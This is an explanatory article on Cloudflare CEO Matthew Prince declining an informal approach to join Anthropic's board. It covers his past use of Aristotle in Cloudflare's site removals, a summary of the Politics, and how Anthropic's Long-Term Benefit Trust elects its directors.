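# Matthew Prince's refusal of an approach about Anthropic's board

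## What Prince said in May 2026 and what can be confirmed

Matthew Prince is the co-founder and chief executive of Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company. In May 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had informally approached him about joining its board, and that he had declined. He also said he had sent a copy of Aristotle's *Politics* to Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who co-founded and run Anthropic. This is a paraphrase of his post, which is the only account of the exchange to have surfaced. No news organisation appears to have reported the approach independently, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed or denied it.

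### The people and the companies

Prince started Cloudflare at Harvard Business School in 2009, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince About Internet History*, and Cloudflare (2026) gives 27 September 2010 as its launch date. When someone requests a page from a website that uses Cloudflare, the request goes first to a Cloudflare server, which can block an attack, return a stored copy of the page, or pass the request on to the site's own server. Prince was also in the news in the month of the post because Cloudflare had cut a fifth of its workforce after posting record revenue. Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, reported Prince's view that AI had made a whole category of workers obsolete. Nothing connects those cuts to the approach from Anthropic.

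The choice of book makes some sense. The *Politics* is a fourth-century BC treatise on how communities govern themselves, and Prince had already brought up Aristotle when discussing his business in public, including in an interview with Patel, *Why Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince is the internet’s unlikely defender*.

The Amodeis founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where Dario had led research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists him as chief executive and her as president. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, so it was still private when Prince posted and had far fewer duties to disclose its affairs than Cloudflare, whose shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

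A board of directors oversees a company, appoints and can remove its chief executive, and approves its largest decisions. A seat on Anthropic's board would therefore have given Prince a vote on whether Dario Amodei remained chief executive. Directors have legal duties, broadly, to inform themselves properly before they decide and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. They do not manage the business from day to day, and many chief executives sit on another company's board, so joining Anthropic's would not in itself have required Prince to leave Cloudflare.

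Anthropic's directors have a further obligation because the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law, which governs the company, leaves most of the balancing to the directors' judgment. An informed director with no personal stake in a decision satisfies the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Although the purpose is meant to benefit the public, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares.

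The choice of directors matters a good deal at a company like Anthropic, because two boards could work from the same corporate purpose, make opposite decisions about releasing a model, and both stay within the law. A new director would share in that discretion, which is some reason to care about the approach to Prince even though he refused it.

### How much weight the post can bear

Prince's word is fairly good evidence for the basic claim that somebody sounded him out. He took part in the conversation, wrote under his own name, and named a company and two people who could have contradicted him. He also described only an approach, while someone inflating the story would more likely have said that Anthropic offered him a seat.

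There is reason for some caution about Prince's account, because people who describe invitations they turned down have an interest in how the invitation sounds. A remark over dinner ("would you ever consider our board?") can become an approach in the retelling without anyone lying. Anthropic's silence does little to settle this, since companies rarely discuss people they considered for a board. Anthropic would probably stay silent if Prince's account were accurate, and also if its leaders thought he had exaggerated but did not want a public quarrel with the head of Cloudflare.

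The details are much less certain than the core of Prince's account. He attributed the approach to Anthropic but did not identify who made it. It could have been one of the Amodeis, another director, an investor, or a recruiter working from a list. The gift of the book to the Amodeis does not show that they made the approach, since they are the company's two most senior executives and would have been the natural recipients in any case.

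The date of the approach is also unknown. Prince told the story in May 2026 but did not say the approach happened then, and it could have come at any point after Anthropic's founding in 2021. Over that period, the company grew from a small research group into one of the leading AI developers. An approach in 2022 would have come from a young company looking for an experienced founder, while one in the spring of 2026 would have looked more like preparation for becoming a public company. The possible conflicts of interest with Cloudflare would also have been different.

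It is also unclear which seat anyone had in mind. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as controlling the board. Its trustees have the right to elect a majority of the directors. The person who spoke to Prince may therefore have had no power to seat him, and may not have consulted those who did.

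Prince reported that he declined, but his reason is unclear. The book he sent, the *Politics*, is about who should rule and how, so he may have objected to the way Anthropic governs itself. That is a reasonable guess, but the gift doesn't confirm it, because the same book could accompany a criticism, friendly advice or a joke between people who know each other. He might also have refused because he lacked time or because his company's lawyers advised it, and still sent the book.

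### Why a sounding-out leaves so little trace

An informal approach is a sounding-out of a possible director before any nomination, vote or offer. Typically someone close to the board asks whether the person would be interested, how much time they have, and whether their other commitments would get in the way. If the answers are encouraging, the candidate meets the other directors, the company's lawyers check for conflicts of interest, and whoever has the right to propose directors formally nominates the candidate. Those entitled to fill the seat then vote. In a Delaware company these are ordinarily the shareholders, although the directors in office can usually fill a vacancy between shareholder meetings. The candidate joins the board only after being elected and accepting the seat.

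Prince's account covers only the beginning of this sequence. It does not establish that Anthropic nominated him, or that its board or trustees wanted him. A company filling one seat may sound out several people and go no further with most of them.

Because such approaches are informal, the candidate can decline without publicly rejecting anyone, and the company can drop the idea after a conversation without withdrawing an offer. The informality also means that little gets written down, and any records, such as an email, a recruiter's notes or perhaps a line in a committee's minutes, stay private.

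The absence of any official record of the approach is not evidence against it. Even if Anthropic had been a public company, disclosure rules would have made little difference, because they cover people who agree to join a board. US securities rules require a listed company to announce a new director elected between shareholder meetings, normally within four business days, and to name its nominees in the papers it sends to shareholders before a vote. A company filing an S-1 must list its directors and anyone it has chosen to become one. Cloudflare has to tell its shareholders which other public companies' boards its directors sit on, but that requirement does not cover an invitation that Prince turned down.

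### An approach that a witness later described

Private approaches of this sort occasionally come to light in more detail. In one of the better documented cases, Dario Amodei was the person approached. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Over the next few days, Amodei and members of that board were in contact about him replacing Altman and about merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither happened, and Altman returned as chief executive within the week.

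Journalists were the first to make it public. The Information reported the merger proposal on 20 November. Reuters then reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that OpenAI's directors had approached Amodei about both the job and a merger, and that he had turned down both. At that stage the evidence was in one respect weaker than the evidence for Prince's story, because the sources were anonymous and readers could not tell how close they had been to the talks.

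Almost two years later, sworn testimony confirmed the core of the merger story. Ilya Sutskever, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman, gave a deposition in October 2025 in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. Sutskever testified that there had been a proposal to merge with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. He said that he had been unhappy about the idea and that his fellow directors had been more supportive.

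Sutskever's testimony did not confirm everything. Reuters reported that the board had approached Anthropic, but Sutskever, a board member at the time, said under oath that he did not know whether Helen Toner, another director, had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He also recalled that the idea failed over practical obstacles Anthropic had raised, which is not quite the same as Amodei simply declining. The case went to trial in 2026, and *AI Bulletin · week of May 18–22, 2026* (2026) lists NPR's report of 18 May that the jury had dismissed all of Musk's claims. The jury did not have to decide who had contacted whom in November 2023, so the corroboration rests on the testimony, not on a court finding.

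The comparison is mainly useful for interpreting Prince's word "approached." When two groups already know each other and are talking, the people involved can honestly disagree about who approached whom, or not know. If someone from Anthropic ever describes the conversation with Prince, their account is more likely to differ from his on this point than on whether the conversation took place.

Such an account may never appear. OpenAI's directors acted during a public crisis, when reporters were calling everyone involved, and a well-funded opponent later obtained the power to question them under oath. Prince's refusal led to no crisis or lawsuit. Unless he, someone at Anthropic, or one of its trustees says more, his post will probably remain the only source for the story.

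## Prince's use of Aristotle since 2017 and what the Politics argues

A problem in his own business led Prince to Aristotle. Between 2017 and 2022, Cloudflare cut off three websites notorious for hatred or harassment, and each time Prince publicly explained why such decisions made him uneasy. His explanations focused less on free speech than on legitimacy, meaning whether other people can accept the decision-maker's right to decide.

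### Three websites and the power to remove them

On 16 August 2017 Cloudflare announced that it had dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes an email to his staff in which he called them "assholes" and wrote that "I'd had enough." Fortune (2017) reported that he also called the decision "arbitrary" in an internal email, and acknowledged that he held too much power over what stayed online.

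Prince spent most of the public post arguing against what he had just done. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the site so that they could knock it offline with a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. A site with enemies will go down without a large network to protect it, so a company that withdraws its protection in effect lets attackers decide whether the site stays online. Prince called this vigilante justice. He also expected that anyone publishing online would soon need one of a few giant networks, whose owners would then largely determine what could appear there.

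Prince thought due process mattered more than freedom of speech, which he supported but regarded as a very American idea. By due process he meant that people who take part in a system should be able to know the rules it will follow, and that decisions should be public and not arbitrary. He wrote that courts, legislators and law enforcement had the "political legitimacy and predictability" to restrict content, and that companies should not do it. His own decision failed that standard, because Cloudflare's terms of service let it drop anyone at its sole discretion and did not say that a customer could lose its account for accusing the company of sympathizing with it.

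Prince also expected the decision to make later demands to remove sites harder to resist. Since 2013 Cloudflare had published a list of things it had never done, including dropping a customer because of political pressure. He wrote that the company would now debate at length whether that item could stay on the list, and that it would find it a little harder to argue with a government that wanted a site taken down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that Fortune quoted, similarly worried that others would soon use any tactic used against neo-Nazis on people with better opinions.

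According to Cloudflare, Prince asked its policy team to consult widely and look for an answer. Two years later they still had no settled rule for a case like 8chan, a largely unmoderated message board. In August 2019 a gunman killed at least 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a screed on the site. *Cesspool of Hate* (Savov, 2019) reported that Cloudflare would end 8chan's service at midnight Pacific time.

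In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince also linked the site to earlier attacks on mosques in Christchurch and a synagogue in Poway, California. He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He now said Cloudflare would tolerate reprehensible content but not platforms that had directly inspired tragedies and were "lawless by design." He had little doubt that 8chan would find another provider, as the Daily Stormer had, and said Cloudflare had therefore solved its own problem but not the internet's.

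In the same post he replaced due process with the rule of law, which he took to require transparent and consistent policies. He called it a framework for how governments ensure their legitimacy, and said that Cloudflare judged its own rules by it. Nearly a fifth of the 10,000 biggest internet properties then used the company's network, but in his view commercial success gave it no political legitimacy to judge content. He also wrote that companies like Cloudflare, which carry content without being visible to users, "cannot be transparent and consistent about their policies." If that is right, Cloudflare could not have been a proper judge of 8chan, however careful it was. He removed the site anyway, and admitted that he had not yet defined a policy for the next case.

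In 2022 Prince tried to give up the power to withdraw security services. At the end of August he and Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy, wrote that discussions with policymakers since the earlier removals had persuaded them that the company should not hold that power. They said these services most resembled a utility. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* notes that their post never mentioned Kiwi Farms, although Cloudflare was then under pressure over the site, a forum whose users stalked and harassed people. Fortune (2022) reported that Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, had started the campaign against it.

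The policy lasted a few days. On Saturday 3 September, Prince announced that Cloudflare had blocked Kiwi Farms, and called this a dangerous decision that the company was not comfortable with. His reason, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, was that targeted threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into "an unprecedented emergency." He denied that the campaign was the direct reason for the block. He said Cloudflare was committed to protecting customers even when they offended "popular opinion or even our own morals" (SiliconANGLE, 2022).

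Cloudflare's reasons improved somewhat across the three cases. It made the first removal because of an insult to the company and the last because of an imminent danger to life, a standard that a stranger could apply without knowing Prince's mood. But the procedure hardly changed. In 2022, as in 2017, Cloudflare's leaders made the decision and then explained it publicly, and no outside body was responsible for reviewing it.

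### What Prince has said about Aristotle

In the interview that Patel released on 8 April 2024, Prince said that his reading of Aristotle dated from the Daily Stormer affair. He wanted to know how a company in that position could show that it was being thoughtful and responsible, so he took down his old philosophy textbooks. He started with James Madison, the main drafter of the First Amendment, but decided this was the wrong place to begin because people in a country like Germany just roll their eyes at an appeal to the First Amendment. As Prince understood it, Madison had drawn on Aristotle, so he went back and read Aristotle.

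As Prince told it to Patel, Aristotle held that a trustworthy government had to be transparent, consistent and accountable. People had to know what the laws were, and officials had to apply them evenly and obey them themselves. Prince said that Cloudflare was not a government, but that more people used its network each day than lived in any country, so some of the principles by which large organisations earn trust applied to it.

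Neither the 2017 post nor the 2019 post names Aristotle, so the early date rests on Prince's memory. The posts' vocabulary fits his account fairly well, since he asked for public and non-arbitrary decisions in 2017 and for transparent and consistent policies in 2019. His account adds accountability, which is the hardest of the three for Cloudflare to meet. When Patel suggested that Prince had still held the power despite his openness, Prince answered, "Sure," and said that human beings make these decisions and that companies should acknowledge this and set up structures. Patel then asked whether he would prefer a US law that made the decision for him. Prince favoured clear law but would not commit himself, because a global network has to follow many countries' rules and it was not obvious whose should prevail.

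The *Politics* contains no such list of three, and the nearest passages are scattered. Accountability has the best support. Aristotle writes in VI.4 (Book VI, chapter 4) that "every man should be responsible to others" (Benjamin Jowett's 1885 translation), because nothing else restrains the evil in people. Consistency is close to his preference in III.16 for general laws over case-by-case judgment. Transparency is the weakest match. Aristotle recommends in V.8 that officials hand over public money in front of the assembled citizens and deposit copies of the accounts with several bodies. But he also says in III.16 that unwritten custom carries more weight than written law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government earns trust by publishing its rules. Prince's summary resembles a modern lawyer's account of the rule of law more than anything in Aristotle, although it tends to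 agree with him.

### Who rules, and for whose benefit

Aristotle was writing about Greek city-states, many of which had only a few thousand citizens. For him, a constitution is the arrangement of a city's offices, especially the highest one (III.6), and need not be written down. He first asks whom the holders of that highest office serve. A master rules slaves mainly for the master's own benefit. A trainer or a ship's pilot works for the athletes or the crew, and benefits only incidentally, when he exercises with them or because he is aboard too. Aristotle thinks political office should resemble the trainer's work. He says citizens once took turns at it as a burden, but office had become so profitable that men now wanted to hold it permanently, as if they were invalids who stayed healthy only while in power.

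A constitution is therefore sound if the rulers aim at the common interest, and corrupt if they aim at their own. Combined with the number of rulers, this yields six types (III.7):

| Who rules | For the common interest | For the rulers' own interest |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity, or constitutional government | Democracy |

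Aristotle adds in III.8 that the real difference between the last two corrupt forms, oligarchy and democracy, is wealth rather than numbers. In an oligarchy the rich rule for their own benefit, and in a democracy the poor do. Oligarchies have few rulers only because the rich happen to be few everywhere.

Aristotle's idea of the common interest was narrow by modern standards. He excluded women from citizenship and defended slavery in Book I of the Politics, so a sound constitution, as he understood it, served the good of free men.

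Aristotle's test also differs from Prince's. Aristotle classifies governments by what the rulers aim at, so a king who consults nobody passes if he governs for everyone's good. Prince's tests concern procedure: whether the rules are known, whether officials apply them evenly, and whether someone can call the officials to account. The two approaches can still complement each other, because outsiders cannot see a ruler's aims and have to judge by something they can observe. But someone could pass Aristotle's test and fail all of Prince's, and a benevolent founder who ran a company by instinct would come close to doing so.

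### Whether the many judge better than the few

In III.11 Aristotle gives a reason to doubt that rule by the wisest people best serves the common interest. A crowd of ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a dinner to which many guests contribute can be better than one that a single host pays for. Each person has some share of virtue and practical sense. Different people notice different parts of a poem or a piece of music, and together they judge the whole.

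Aristotle considers the objection that only people who understand government should choose or judge those who govern, just as only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has treated a patient correctly. His first reply is that a group, if not too debased, may judge as well as the experts or better, even though each member alone is a worse judge. His second is that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder, and the diner judges a meal better than the cook.

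Aristotle doubts that the argument for the many holds for every crowd, and says that for some it plainly fails. He recommends a division of labour that he credits to the Athenian lawgiver Solon. Ordinary citizens elect the officials and hold them to account afterwards, but do not hold high office individually. So the case for the many is strongest for choosing and checking rulers, and much weaker for making technical decisions.

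### The law against the best man

Aristotle opens the main argument in III.15 by asking whether it is better to be ruled by the best man or the best laws. The case for the man is that laws are written in general terms and cannot cover every circumstance, and that in any skilled work it is foolish to follow written rules strictly. Even in Egypt, a doctor could change the prescribed treatment after the fourth day, or sooner at his own risk. The case for laws is that they are free of the passions every human being has. A king may lose his temper or favour a friend, with nothing to correct him.

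In III.16, the law's defenders argue that among people who are roughly equal, it is unjust for one to rule all the others permanently. Equals should take turns ruling, and an arrangement for taking turns is already a law. Anyone who asks for a human ruler "adds an element of the beast," in Jowett's translation, whereas "the law is reason unaffected by desire." They reject the comparison with medicine because a doctor gains nothing by treating one patient worse than another, while people in office do many things out of spite or favour. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed his doctor would rather be treated by the textbook.

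A hypothetical case shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a city has decent laws and a ruler who is right nine times out of ten when he and the law disagree. In ten such disputes, the ruler would make nine good decisions and one bad one, while officials applying the law as written would make one good decision and nine bad ones. The supporter of the best man in III.15 says that this settles the question, and that anyone who still prefers the law cares more about following a rule than about deciding correctly.

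The law's defenders would reject that count because it treats the ruler's mistakes as random. According to III.16, doctors who are ill call in other doctors, since people judge badly where their own interests and feelings are involved. The one dispute in ten that the ruler gets wrong is therefore likely to be about his brother's land or whether he should remain in office. A mistake of that kind could easily harm the city more than the other nine decisions helped it.

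They would add that a city can learn from the nine cases the law got wrong. According to III.16, laws can be amended in the light of experience. If six of the nine involve the same flaw, a fixed fine for late grain deliveries that makes no allowance for storms, one amendment corrects all six, and the law then gives the correct answer in seven cases of ten. No general rule would have caught the other three, but the law trains officials to use their best judgment in such cases. If they get two right, the city does as well as it did under the ruler, and it no longer depends on his staying honest or on the character of his son. Aristotle raises the problem of succession in III.15, where he says that a king with ordinary children would need more than human virtue to refuse them the throne.

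Defenders of the ruler have decent answers to some of this. Amending a law takes time, and merchants go on paying unjust fines until it is amended. Aristotle himself warns in II.8 against changing laws lightly, since people obey them largely out of habit and frequent changes weaken that habit. Praise of law as free from passion also tends to hide a difficulty he raises in III.10. People write the laws, and if the rich wrote them for their own benefit, obeying them faithfully will not make the city just.

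Aristotle comes close to a compromise in III.15, where he says that there must be laws and that they should hold except where they miss the mark. This leaves open who decides when a law has missed. If the ruler decides, the law binds him only when he agrees with it. Aristotle leans towards giving the decision to a body of citizens, who are harder to corrupt than one man, just as a large quantity of water is harder to foul than a small one. Prince faced this difficulty over Kiwi Farms. He and Starzak had published a general rule, a case arose that the rule seemed to handle badly, and the company that had made the rule also declared the exception. He may well have been right about the danger, but everyone else still had to rely on his being right.

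It is unclear how much of III.16 is Aristotle's own view. He presents the chapter largely as a report of what opponents of kingship say, and in III.17 he answers that their arguments may hold for some peoples but not others. A reader who quotes the line about the beast as his settled opinion therefore claims too much.

### The person who outclasses everyone

Aristotle's exception, described in III.13, is someone whose virtue and political ability are so great that everyone else's combined cannot compare. Such a person would be like a god among men, and laws made for equals would not apply to him. Aristotle recalls a fable in which the hares demand equal rights in the assembly of the beasts and the lions ask them where their claws and teeth are.

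Cities got rid of people who stood far above the rest. Democracies such as Athens did this by ostracism, a vote to send a man away for a fixed period without convicting him of anything. Aristotle finds some justice in this. He argues that a painter would not leave one foot out of proportion, however beautiful it was, and a chorus master would not keep a singer who drowned out the others. But he would prefer lawgivers to design the constitution so that nobody needs ostracism, and he complains that cities mostly used it for factional purposes.

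Aristotle thinks it would be wrong to expel someone who stands out in virtue, rather than merely in wealth or popularity, and absurd for the others to rule over such a person. The only option left is for everyone to obey willingly and make that person king for life. He confirms this in III.17 for an individual or a whole family. So the *Politics* contains a defence of rule by the supremely wise as well as the best-known ancient case against it.

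The exception would probably apply rarely. A ruler who judges better than the law nine times out of ten does not qualify, because he has only shown that he is better than the written code. Under III.13, he must outweigh all his fellow citizens combined, and Aristotle has already given reasons in III.11 for thinking that a group can judge better than its best member. Aristotle also says little about how a city could tell a real paragon from a gifted man with devoted followers, and the city would have to be sure before giving anyone power for life.

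### Ordinary cities and how they fall

In Book IV, Aristotle turns to what most cities can manage, and in IV.11 he proposes a constitution that rests on people of middling wealth. He says the very rich grow up unused to obeying anyone and the very poor become too submissive to govern, so a city of only these two groups is a city of masters and slaves, in which the rich despise the poor and the poor envy the rich. People in the middle neither covet their neighbours' goods nor attract plots against their own. The constitution is most stable where the middle group outnumbers the other two together, but outnumbering either one also helps, because the middle can then join the weaker side and stop the stronger from taking over.

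This argument is about the balance of power and doesn't require anyone to be especially wise. A city with a large middle group can survive mediocre leaders because no faction is strong enough to rewrite the constitution for its own benefit.

Book V deals with how constitutions break down. The general cause is a quarrel over equality (V.1). Democrats reason that men who are equally free should be equal in everything, while oligarchs reason that men who are unequal in wealth should be unequal in everything. Each side revolts when it gets less than it thinks it deserves. The immediate causes include insolence, fear, contempt, and the disproportionate growth of one person's or group's power (V.2–3).

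Collapse can also begin with a concession that looks harmless. Thurii, a Greek colony in southern Italy, had a law that a general could serve again only after a five-year gap (V.7). Some young commanders who were popular with the soldiers wanted to repeal it so they could stay in command. The magistrates responsible resisted at first, then agreed, thinking they would lose only this one law. They could not stop the changes that followed, and the commanders' party ended up running the city as a closed oligarchy.

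As remedies, Aristotle recommends guarding against small breaches of the law, which add up just as small expenses use up a fortune, and preventing officials from profiting from their office (V.8). He says the highest officials should be loyal to the constitution as well as competent and just (V.9). He also thinks that rulers who accept limits last longer. In V.11 he tells how King Theopompus of Sparta gave up some of his authority to the ephors, a board of elected overseers. When his wife asked whether he was not ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited, he said he was not, since "the power which I leave to them will be more lasting."

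### What the gift could have meant

Without an explanation from Prince, the evidence for what he meant by the gift is what he has said elsewhere and what the book contains.

He may have intended a warning about rule by the wise. Anthropic's trustees can choose most of its directors, and someone who distrusts arrangements that depend on a few people's good judgment would find support in III.16 and in II.5, where Aristotle criticises Plato's *Republic* for having the same people rule permanently. Prince had also told his own staff that he held too much power, and he might have thought the same of the Amodeis. But the *Politics* is a strange choice for such a warning, because it also recommends lifelong kingship for a person of supreme virtue (III.17). In addition, no criticism by Prince of Anthropic's governance has come to light.

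Advice on building institutions is closer to how he has used Aristotle. In the interview with Patel he was looking for principles that a large company could adopt, not condemning anyone, and he was proud that much bigger companies called Cloudflare for advice when they ran into similar problems. Books IV to VI, which discuss audits, terms of office and the selection of officials, would suit that purpose. The main difficulty with this reading is that he had turned down the chance to become a director, who can do far more for a company's institutions than a book can. That objection is weaker if practical reasons kept him off the board. This reading also overlaps with the warning, since a person who explains how to limit power usually thinks that somebody has too much of it.

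Simple courtesy is the least likely of these explanations for the gift, though not by much. A book softens a refusal, and Prince, who has talked about Aristotle on a podcast, might well send Aristotle. He may also have meant it partly as a joke, because Anthropic calls the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave a constitution. But there is little evidence that he habitually recommends the *Politics*. In 2024 he spoke of his "Aristotle textbooks" without naming the work. He also mentioned the gift publicly alongside his refusal, which people seldom do with a mere thank-you present, although they also mention presents that make a good story.

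## How Anthropic filled its board from 2021 to May 2026

Stockholders elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the others. Neither votes on the other's candidates, so whether anyone at Anthropic could have promised Prince a seat depends on which seat it was.

### Who elects whom

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state of Delaware, divides the board seats among classes of stock. At most companies, the stockholders vote together on every director. Holders of Anthropic's voting common stock, who include the founders, fill some of the seats. Investors with voting preferred stock, which carries extra financial rights, fill one. The trustees fill the rest by voting Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries almost no financial claim on the company.

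According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the documents for the company's 2021 funding round already provided for such a body, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023. Stockholders therefore chose the whole board for the first two years. Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its $450 million Series C funding round. At the same time, it added a board seat for investors in that round and later ones.

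The Trust's power over Anthropic's board was to grow from one of five seats to two and then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who had helped to draft the plan, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic reasoned that a young company often works best with few people to satisfy, while a mature one affects society more and needs stronger checks. It also wanted time to correct an experimental design.

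The dates come from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, obtained a copy from Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The Trust would gain the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024. A reader's comment on that article quotes the rule for the third seat, which was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The November date implies that the board made that finding around March 2024, so fundraising brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

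The Trust gained the right to elect directors on those dates but was free to use it later. The trustees elect a director by choosing a candidate and voting their Class T stock. No other stockholder votes, and the sitting directors have no formal veto. The trustees can also remove a director they elected. They cannot order a director how to vote, because every director owes the same legal duties to the company, whoever elected them.

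### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of RAND, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, both charities working in poorer countries; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. After that, the trustees elected their colleagues and successors to one-year terms. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but do not need their consent.

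Anthropic's board chose the original trustees, who would later choose most of the board. This link weakened as those trustees left. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The Trust added Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background Anthropic described as law, governance and international affairs, joined on 21 January 2026, and Bahl and Robinson left. Shah, who chairs the Trust, was then the only trustee Anthropic's board had selected. Other trustees had chosen the rest, with input from the company.

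### How stockholders could change the arrangement

Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend the Trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees, which Anthropic calls a failsafe.

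The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained specifies the supermajority needed to amend its terms on the Trust. Stockholders can reach it by voting class by class, or with a higher share of all votes excluding the Trust's.

| Stock that must vote in favour | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Class by class: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Class by class: preferred stock from the 2021 round | More than 50% | At least 50% |
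| Class by class: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Alternatively: all voting stock counted together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The Trust is fairly safe from abolition by either the founders or the outside investors alone, but much less safe if the two groups act together. If all the outside investors wanted to abolish it in 2026 and all the founders wanted to keep it, the class-by-class route would fail for lack of the founders' stock. The alternative would work only if the founders, and anyone who sided with them, held no more than 15% of the votes. If both groups wanted the Trust gone, they could probably reach the threshold easily.

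The certificate also requires at least 75% of the directors to approve such a change, which means four of five or six of seven. Two dissenting directors could therefore block it on a board of either size. Once the trustees had elected most of the board, stockholders could not reach 75% without some of the directors the Trust had elected. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that stockholders can act without the trustees. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic was describing a different document, the Trust Agreement, which it had not published. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) studied a later version of the certificate in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, also found no way in it for stockholders to override the Trust, and presumed that the mechanism was in the agreement.

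### The appointments

By late 2023 the board appears to have had four members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and it is unclear which stockholders elected him. Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, the venture capital firm that led the Series C. She holds the preferred investors' seat and has probably held it since Anthropic created it in 2023. The company said it wanted the seat so that its investors' perspectives would be represented directly, which is probably enough to explain her election.

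The Trust filled its first seat in May 2024 with Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Daniela Amodei praised his experience as a founder. Kreps mentioned expanding the business, building AI that companies could trust and raising the standard for releasing it responsibly. Muehlhauser left at the same time to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, so the board still had four members.

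In May 2025 the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, ran it for over 25 years, and had sat on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. In Anthropic's announcement, Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. He said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI, and "to help humanity progress." He described the company as optimistic about AI's benefits but very aware of the economic, social and safety problems.

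Chris Liddell joined on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Daniela Amodei said that as AI affected society more, the company was looking for exactly his kind of judgement, formed across technology, public service and governance. Bloomberg noted that he had played a key role in taking General Motors public. That experience would have been useful to a company that filed for a share sale eight months later, although Anthropic did not give it as a reason. Liddell explained his decision in Anthropic's announcement by saying that the governance of a transformative technology matters as much as the technology. He called Anthropic's combination of capable and responsible AI critical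 for the future.

On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Daniela Amodei compared Anthropic's aims for AI to getting drugs safely to patients in a heavily regulated industry. Shah said Narasimhan had spent his career handling breakthrough science responsibly.

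These explanations come from press announcements, in which new directors routinely praise the company, so they are weak evidence of why Hastings and Liddell accepted. They are better evidence of what Anthropic and the Trust wanted in a director. All four directors who joined from 2024 onwards had run large organisations or their finances, and between them they also had experience of government, regulated products and philanthropy. None had made a career in AI research or AI safety.

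### A majority that lasted 38 days

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. A majority of the seven-member board is four, but in its announcements Anthropic identified only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as Trust appointees. The fourth could be Liddell, whose announcement did not mention who had elected him, or Daniela Amodei. It is unlikely to be both, because the Trust would then already have had a majority, with four of the six directors, before Narasimhan joined.

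Daniela Amodei is a more plausible candidate than she may seem. The 2024 certificate gave the common stockholders one of five seats, the preferred investors one, and, from November 2024, the Trust three. After Hastings joined, the directors were the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. Unless Anthropic had changed the certificate by then, one of the Amodeis held a seat that the Trust had the right to fill.

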